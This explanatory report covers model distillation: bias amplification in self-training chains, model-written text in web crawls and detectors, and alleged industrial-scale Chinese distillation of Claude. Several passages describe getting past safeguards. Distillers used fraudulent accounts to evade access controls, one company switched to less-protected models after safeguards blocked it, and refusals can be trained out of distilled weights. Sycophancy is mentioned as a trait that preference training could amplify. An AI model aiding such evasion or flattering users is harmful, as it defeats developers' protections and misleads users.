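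The theory of iterated learning studies chains in which each learner learns from the previous one's output. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) credits Griffiths and Kalish with the finding that what passes down such a chain comes to reflect the learners themselves. Suppose every learner has a prior of 60% for habit A and 40% for habit B, and sees one example that shows its teacher's habit correctly only 55% of the time. If learners choose each habit with the probability they assign it after seeing the example, the chain settles at 60% A, whatever habit it started with. If they always choose the more probable habit, they choose A even after an example of B, because 0.6 × 0.45 is more than 0.4 × 0.55, and the chain becomes 100% A.

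This may explain much of the conflict. Roe and colleagues implanted the traits, and every restart brought back a model that lacked them, so the theory would predict decay. A bias from pretraining, however, is present in every fresh copy. Guo and colleagues describe their chains this way, treating the model's built-in preference for common patterns as the prior. This would explain why regular verb forms spread despite the restarts.

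In a more direct test, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for five rounds on short biographies it had written itself. The model wrote them either by continuing the openings of real biographies or by following three examples. The bias score measures how much the model's success at recognising a person's profession differs between men and women.

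| | Continuing real openings | Following examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on its own text | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| After five rounds, same model updated each time | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| After five rounds, restarted each time | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Restarting didn't prevent the bias from growing, as expected if the bias was already in the starting model. The apparent exception is the continually updated model that followed examples, whose score reached 18.8 in the second round before falling back. By the end, that model did no better than guessing on MMLU, so the gap may have closed because it had become worse at the task. The scores also fluctuated between rounds, and results from one very small model aren't enough to answer the question.

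Of the set-ups tested, repeated preference training of a single model is the most likely to amplify a trait. A company that keeps updating one model on user ratings is using a fairly similar set-up. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a trait that could plausibly be amplified this way, since users may consistently prefer answers that agree with them. Imitation by a fresh copy usually preserves or weakens an implanted trait, but it protects much less against a bias that the fresh copy already has.

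## Model-written text in web training data

A developer can distil another company's model by accident. Chatbots now write a good deal of the public web, so a developer who pretrains on web pages also trains on chatbot text. Unintended distillation means training on another model's text because it was in the crawled data, without choosing to use it. Phi-4's distillation, by contrast, was deliberate, because Microsoft chose the teacher and checked some of its answers. Leaked test questions are a separate problem. They raise a model's score because the answers were in its training data, whether a person or a model wrote them.

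The student's loss is the same as in sequence-level distillation, but the developer doesn't know which model wrote a page, what prompt the model was answering or whether a person corrected the text.

### From a chatbot to a training set

Model-written text reaches a new model only if someone publishes it, a crawler stores the page, the page passes filters, and a developer trains on the filtered data. The crawler often belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new archive of web pages about once a month. FineWeb is a public pretraining dataset built by filtering those archives.

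*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the chess experiments) traced one page along this route. The page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl stored 53 Nepenthes pages in 2025. Two of its crawls held 36 of them, and the researchers found one of those 36 in the FineWeb documents from the same crawls. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second.

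One page in 36 is about the expected rate, because a reproduction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of archived maze pages. FineWeb's language filter scored the page as English with a confidence of 0.985, but that score doesn't measure quality. Generated text can therefore get into a training set by this route. The case provides little evidence about distillation, because Nepenthes only strings together words that tend to follow each other and has no skills that a student model could learn.

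### How much of the web is model-written

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured AI-generated text on new pages. The study sampled pages from the Internet Archive, took the oldest stored copy of each, and ran its longest paragraph through a commercial detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, for the Pew Research Center) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured old and new pages together, using Common Crawl.

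| | Dolezal and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | New, English | All ages, English | All ages and languages, at least 500 characters |
| Sample | Monthly, August 2022 to May 2025 | 490,000 pages, 2021 to July 2026 | 5.1 million pages, 2019 to August 2026 |
| Detector | Pangram v3 | Open Pangram | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for pages with English |
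| Corrected for detector errors | No | No | Yes |
| Latest share written or edited by AI | 35% | 10% | 24% (32.8% of English-only pages) |

The first two results are compatible because a crawl contains many pages older than ChatGPT. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, and those pages aren't a random subset.

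It's harder to reconcile 10% with 32.8%, since both figures describe English pages from the same archive, a month apart, and rely on the same detector. One difference is the correction for errors. If a detector flags a share s of model-written pages and a share f of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Pew's detector flagged 10% of pages, and about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. In Visokay and colleagues' benchmarks, the same detector caught about 72.5% of fully generated English text. Correcting for these false positives and misses would put the true share at 9/71.5, or about 12.6%. For the true share to be 32.8%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of model-written pages.

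The cut-off probably matters more. Pew chose one that agreed closely with a commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues used one that flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so it was probably less strict and caught more lightly edited text. They also removed menus and other boilerplate first, and left out very short pages.

Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% for their overall estimate, but this only covers uncertainty within their statistical model. They have no recent web pages of known authorship, so if the detector got better at catching AI text, it would look just like an increase in AI text. Their model separates the two largely by assumption. For English pages in mid-2026, a range of a tenth to a third seems more realistic.

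Looser definitions of AI-written pages give higher estimates. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, which reported that 74% of new web pages include some AI content.

The studies all show that the share is rising and varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues put the increase at 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and 8.1 points a year since. They estimate that AI wrote or edited 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, which include many small-business and personal sites, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked sites. The figure is 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for .edu and .gov.

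### Why detectors disagree

Open Pangram learned from labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, without any such training. On one benchmark of fully generated English text, each detector caught about 72%. Open Pangram flagged 94% of texts that people had written together with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much AI involvement makes a text count as AI-written. Visokay and colleagues' model implies that Binoculars did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so their estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

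Even detectors from the same company differ. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3 agreed on 96% of pages, but two detectors that each flagged a random 5% of pages would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61.

Detectors also make more errors on some writers' text than on others'. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, and in a benchmark of other languages it caught only 36% of the model-written text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that seven widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers, but hardly any by American eighth-graders. That test dates from 2023, and newer detectors may do better.

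Liang instead estimates the share of model-written text in a whole collection without classifying individual documents. If a word appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 2% of model-written ones and 0.29% of those in a new collection, then about 10% of the collection is model-written, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. The real method combines many words. On mixtures of human and AI peer reviews, its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. However, it requires comparable human text and can't identify which pages a developer should remove.

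### What the filters keep

Zhang and colleagues also tested fluent text from Poison Fountain, a service that gives crawlers text with deliberate errors. About 70% of the text documents they audited contained at least one defect, such as an invented fact. The table shows how much survived their reproductions of three public filtering pipelines.

| | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
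| Archived maze pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Fluent text with errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb seems to have kept a larger share of the faulty text than of ordinary web pages overall, but only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. If FineWeb kept only English pages, it kept about 31% of them, more than twice the rate for the faulty text. Much of the faulty text resembled technical documentation, and FineWeb's filters kept only 0.3% of real technical documentation, so the errors were not the reason the faulty text was removed.

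Quality classifiers, small models trained to recognise good pages, may favour chatbot text. The one in DCLM-baseline rated 42.6% of the faulty text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. If a quarter of all pages are model-written and a filter keeps them at twice the rate of human pages, they make up 40% of the filtered data, or 14% if it keeps them at half the rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ordinary chatbot text, so it's unclear whether filtering raises or lowers its share.

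### Signs of other models in new ones

A model's mistaken claim about its identity is evidence that it trained on another model's text. In December 2023, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request, citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that ChatGPT text had accidentally got into the web data used to train Grok.

A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned to do so from ChatGPT's text on the web, but a model deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers could make the same mistake. So could a model trained only on what people wrote about ChatGPT, since that was the assistant they mentioned most. Suppose 30% of models deliberately distilled from ChatGPT misidentify themselves, and 20% of models exposed to its text only through web data do. If the two origins were equally likely at first, the mistake raises the probability of deliberate distillation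 only from 50% to 60%. The mistake might even be more common among models exposed by accident, because a careful developer distilling from ChatGPT would delete sentences like "I am ChatGPT" from the training data. The developer's data records would be better evidence, as would a close match between the model's outputs and unpublished ChatGPT outputs.

Shared phrasing, too, can have more than one cause. Bestvater and colleagues found that on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as common between 2023 and 2026, and the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common. A model trained on these pages would probably pick up both habits. But two models can sound alike because their developers tuned them to please similar users.

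There is some evidence that web pages are converging in what they say. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were on average 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and that their sentiment score was about twice as positive. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. These results describe the web, not the models trained on it. The differences may also arise because businesses use chatbots mostly for cheerful marketing pages, which would have been similar anyway.

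A developer could measure how AI-written pages affect models by pretraining two models on the same crawl, replacing those pages in one copy with human pages on the same subjects. None of these web studies trained a model. Dohmatob and colleagues' experiments on model collapse come closest, but their language models didn't train on human writing.

### Capability or mainly style?

Gudibande and colleagues blamed the failure of broad imitation on too little data. Unintended distillation doesn't have that problem. If chatbots wrote a tenth of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set, the student would train on 1.5 trillion chatbot-written tokens, 10,000 times as many as in the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used.

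The scarcity of reasoning traces on the web is a bigger limitation. Most people who publish a chatbot's text leave out the reasoning behind it, and some companies hide the reasoning anyway. Traces that do reach the web are heavily diluted. A thousand traces of 10,000 tokens each would make up less than a millionth of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The *s1* student improved after training on a thousand traces, but its fine-tuning data contained nothing else.

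The web can also spread a teacher's systematic mistakes. If a popular chatbot always gives the same wrong birth year for a minor composer, many pages may repeat it.

Programming is a likely exception, because published code contains the whole solution and people often run it before publishing it. Filtering code does not replace running it. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code passed a public code filter, although two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples they audited had defects.

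Model-written web text probably passes on a teacher's style much more reliably than its reasoning ability. The teachers are also often older and weaker than the student, and Lu and Liu found at most small gains from weak teachers.

### Keeping model text out

If a developer deleted every page flagged by the detector Open Pangram, the model-written share of English-only pages would fall from 32.8% to about 12%, based on Visokay and colleagues' figures. This would also delete 4.5% of the human-written pages and more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual ones.

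Crawls from before ChatGPT contain much less model-written text. When Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from 2019 to 2021, it flagged two as model-written. Old crawls still contain some machine output, though. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) cites a study that found a "shocking" amount of machine-translated text on the web. Old crawls also contain nothing about later events. A developer can add newer pages from trusted sites, but this leaves out rare knowledge that appears only on small sites.

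Developers could also mark their models' text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. This works only if the model's developer adds the mark and later developers can read it. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to evade and suggest certifying human writing instead. They point to standards like C2PA, which attaches a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits. A signature can prove who published a page, but not that they wrote it without a chatbot. Most existing pages have no such record, so a filter that required one would discard nearly all the human writing on the web.

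## Distillation as a route by which frontier capability spreads

A developer that can't build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, can train on the answers of a company that has one. In 2026, American companies and officials argued that Chinese developers were keeping up with them largely in this way. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the followers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The argument has four premises:

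1. Chinese developers collected the outputs of American models on a large scale.
2. They used those outputs to train their own models.
3. The training made those models much better.
4. Without it, they would be further behind.

The evidence is weaker for later items in the list, mainly because an American company can count the requests it receives but can't see how a competitor uses the answers.

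### What the accusers counted

In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. Eleven days later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. (An exchange is one request and its answer.) Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies had to disguise who they were. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures.

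| Company | February report | September report | Period in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

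Every figure is a minimum. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's logs. Even *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, an American think tank that wants to protect the country's lead, describes Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

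The counts also don't measure training data. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their models' work. Moonshot saved at least part of this traffic, but Anthropic doesn't say how much of it went into training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. But the counts leave out transcripts that companies bought from resellers and everything they collected from other American developers.

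The American government has backed the accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memorandum on the subject in April. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

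Part of that advisory can't be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on data it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and they date R1 to early 2025. But their list of sources includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer still. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. The mistake doesn't affect Anthropic's counts, which come from its own servers, but it makes the advisory less useful as a second source.

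Chinese officials deny that distillation is wrong in itself. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes talks in Chengdu in July where American officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to an American official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington's April memorandum is meant to keep access to AI, and competition in it, aligned with American interests.

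Critics can also point to Anthropic's own record. Fortune (2026) notes that the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models. According to Reuters, distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. These replies concern whether the Chinese companies did anything wrong, not whether they collected the data.

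### From answers to training data

The best independent evidence that outputs from American models are used to train Chinese ones comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

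These projects were open and fairly small. Most of the public evidence about the companies' flagship models comes from the accusers. Anthropic says that Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning, converted the transcripts into fine-tuning data, and used the data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It's not obvious how Anthropic could know which models the data was used for, but the companies sometimes revealed their methods. For example, SenseTime, another Chinese company in the September report, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor the training runs.

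Other signs of distillation are more ambiguous. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller would do this, but so would many ordinary customers. The Hindustan Times article mentions Chinese models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but they could equally have learned this from web text.

The most disputed case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so Moonshot would have had to collect the data and train on it within weeks. That's feasible because fine-tuning comes late and can be quick, but pretraining must have been mostly done by then. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* reports that some experts doubt the White House's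 claim that Moonshot built the model by distilling Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly contributed but is nowhere near the whole explanation. He attributes many of the gains to the model's size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model so far.

### How much the training helped

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the blog Interconnects, estimated the volume of data from Anthropic's February figures. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax, this gives

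16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens
16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

or roughly 150 to 400 billion. That could meaningfully improve a model's fine-tuning. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, used a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens. But he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, and he didn't consider distillation crucial to any of the three companies.

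The September figures weaken the part about DeepSeek, whose count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February total. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That probably far overstates the amount of useful training text, because each request in a long coding task can repeat the earlier conversation, and the student needs only Claude's side of it.

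The volume of data is a poor guide to how much a student gains. Muennighoff and colleagues' student improved greatly at competition mathematics after training on 1,000 traces, so 150,000 exchanges could help a model a lot if it lacked the skill in question, though they would help much less if it already reasoned well, as DeepSeek's did. More data can also do harm. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs, for reasons that are hard to predict.

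Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The September report gives no figures for the uplift. A direct way to measure it would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on Claude's answers and one on the best data available without them. Anthropic could run that test on an open Chinese model and publish the scores. Outsiders would learn far more from those scores than from another count of exchanges.

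Sources also disagree about how much reinforcement learning distillation can replace. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A distiller can copy what a model learned this way without repeating all the failed attempts. Lambert argues, however, that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own, in which the model learns from text it wrote itself, so another company's answers can't replace most of the computation. Both views can be right. R1's traces improved a 32-billion-parameter student more than a long run of reinforcement learning did, but R1 was much stronger than that student.

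Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the developers' progress, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert thinks Chinese companies have excellent systems for reinforcement learning despite their shortage of chips. He sees access to American models partly as a substitute for chips, since a developer can pay another company to run the computation.

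American developers distil too, making smaller models from their own larger ones. Lambert's team used other models to write training data for Olmo 3. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Distillation can still help followers most, because the leader has no stronger public model to copy.

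The accusers have commercial and political interests. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, whose models are often cheaper. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued in February that people had wrongly taken rapid Chinese progress as evidence that those limits don't work. These interests are a reason to ask for figures when Anthropic claims that the gains are large, though not a reason to think the counts are false.

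### How far behind the followers are

Recent estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier are fairly close. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, AISI's estimate had been six to ten months. Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, and most likely six.

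The lag without distillation is much harder to estimate. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without it. Hindustan Times reports his estimate without the calculation behind it, so it's best treated as an informed guess.

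The timing is some evidence for the other side. SCSP tracks the gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. The figures up to November 2025 are approximate readings from a chart.

| Date | American lead in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| Mid-2026 (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

Most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024", so on this index China made most of its gains before those campaigns or just as they began. The lead then grew again while the campaigns continued. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, since developers were already training on ChatGPT's answers in 2023. SCSP warns that the index can't separate distillation from China's own engineering progress.

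The index also gives a rough check on the lag. The American frontier rose from about 142 points in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a gap of five points corresponds to a lag of about four months.

According to Mowshowitz, a preliminary score for Kimi K3 fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so any data from Fable doesn't seem to have given it an unusual boost. But earlier models on the trend may also have used distillation, so the result doesn't show how steep the trend would have been without it.

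Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, told staff in July that the company wouldn't use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. His account is the nearest thing to a comparison between developing models with and without distillation. It supports the view that distillation helps, but it covers only one company and includes no figures.

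### Kimi K3 on harder tests

Within hours of its launch, Kimi K3 reached the top of a coding leaderboard run by Arena. It did much worse in a government assessment of its hacking skills, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

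| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability, so the versions sold to the public would have done less.

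Several observers think Chinese models generally look better on public benchmarks than in use. Semafor compares such benchmarks to take-home exams, which are easy to cheat on. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot reported all its scores at the highest effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of American models. The gap with American models would be wider if token budgets were equal.

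The hacking results are consistent with this view, but they don't establish that followers do worse on unpublished tests. Hacking is also a subject that American companies deliberately restrict, so a distiller would get fewer good examples to learn from. A cleaner test would compare models on public and unpublished questions of the same subject and difficulty.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that an American government centre has since rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking so far and judged it able to build complete exploits. Anthropic says Zhipu had prepared for this release by writing hacking challenges and collecting solutions from another American company's top model. Of the published cases, this is the closest match between a skill a company targeted and one its model later had. But a program can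 usually check whether a solution to such a challenge works, so Zhipu could also have used the challenges for reinforcement learning, without any teacher.

### Can a follower overtake?

Zhang mainly objected that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and was unlikely to let it pull ahead. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers had warned in 2024 that relying heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

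Delay alone supports this view. Suppose a follower copies the leader's model perfectly but needs three months to collect its answers and train on them. By then, the leader may have released a better model. The follower will be further behind any model the leader keeps for its own use. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

The argument is weaker if the follower also trains on its own checked answers or combines the strengths of several teachers. The agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best capabilities from each American model. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, a version of which was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well. He considers it unlikely but not impossible that Chinese models will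 pass American ones in a similar way, and says a lot depends on when each company releases its models.

In that example, Anthropic had full access to the teacher. An outside follower sees only the text the leader sells, and needs chips for the extra training that would let its model surpass the teacher. Some Chinese researchers also think the gap could widen if models begin to build their own successors, because companies that rely on distillation may lack the infrastructure for this.

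### Do safeguards transfer with the capability?

Anthropic says that its safeguards don't transfer to a distilled model. Classifiers that screen requests, identity checks and account bans all run outside the model, so a student can't learn them from its answers. A student can learn to refuse, though, because refusals appear in those answers. The student models in Gudibande and colleagues' study learned from ChatGPT to decline certain requests. But a developer who collects answers about coding and reasoning gets few refusals, and can delete those. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, other people can train away any remaining tendency to refuse.

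Kimi K3 helped the two institutes with exploits and attacks without refusing. Moonshot could have added its own safeguards whatever data it used, as any developer of a distilled model can, so the lack of refusals doesn't prove that distillation removed a safeguard.

Anthropic also says, again without giving figures, that its research found that distilling a frontier model can help give a student dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student learns better general reasoning and already has the relevant knowledge. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that training student models on mathematics improved their programming, but such gains were uneven, and some students got worse in other subjects.

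Safeguards on the teacher can still limit what a distiller collects. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and another company's model, which its staff considered less well protected. A company with strict safeguards may therefore protect its own model while the same capability spreads from a competitor's.

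### Countermeasures and their costs

The main technical defence is to hide the teacher's reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes the text less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. These methods include controls on reasoning data, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and limits on suspicious accounts. The estimate can cover only the collection that Anthropic detects.

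Even a large cut in the number of exchanges may leave distillers with enough to be useful. One per cent of DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges is 121,000, more than a hundred times the number of examples in *s1*. Distillers can also go to another company, as Zhipu did.

The safeguards also affect legitimate customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic's system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applies to single requests, the system could block up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks, to make failed attempts expensive. Hindustan Times estimates that the new measures might cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue.

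The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. If a company suspects the wrong customer, altered answers could do more harm than blocked ones, because the customer may not notice the changes.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July that sanctions and trade restrictions would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. Lambert doubts that anyone can fully prevent distillation while companies sell open access to their best models. He expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect. A company could offer a model only inside its own products, but it would lose the developers who build on the model.

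America may also benefit from letting Chinese companies continue to distill its models. Hindustan Times argues that Chinese companies that depend on American models might not overtake them even if America slowed down to make AI safer. If the companies lost that access, they would have more reason to develop their own methods.

The October measures create a rough test of how much distillation matters. If Chinese models depended heavily on Claude's reasoning, those whose training starts after the measures should fall further behind, unless their developers switch to other teachers or use data they have already saved. Few such models are likely to appear before 2027. The result will be hard to interpret because the US government said on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, which could also slow these companies.
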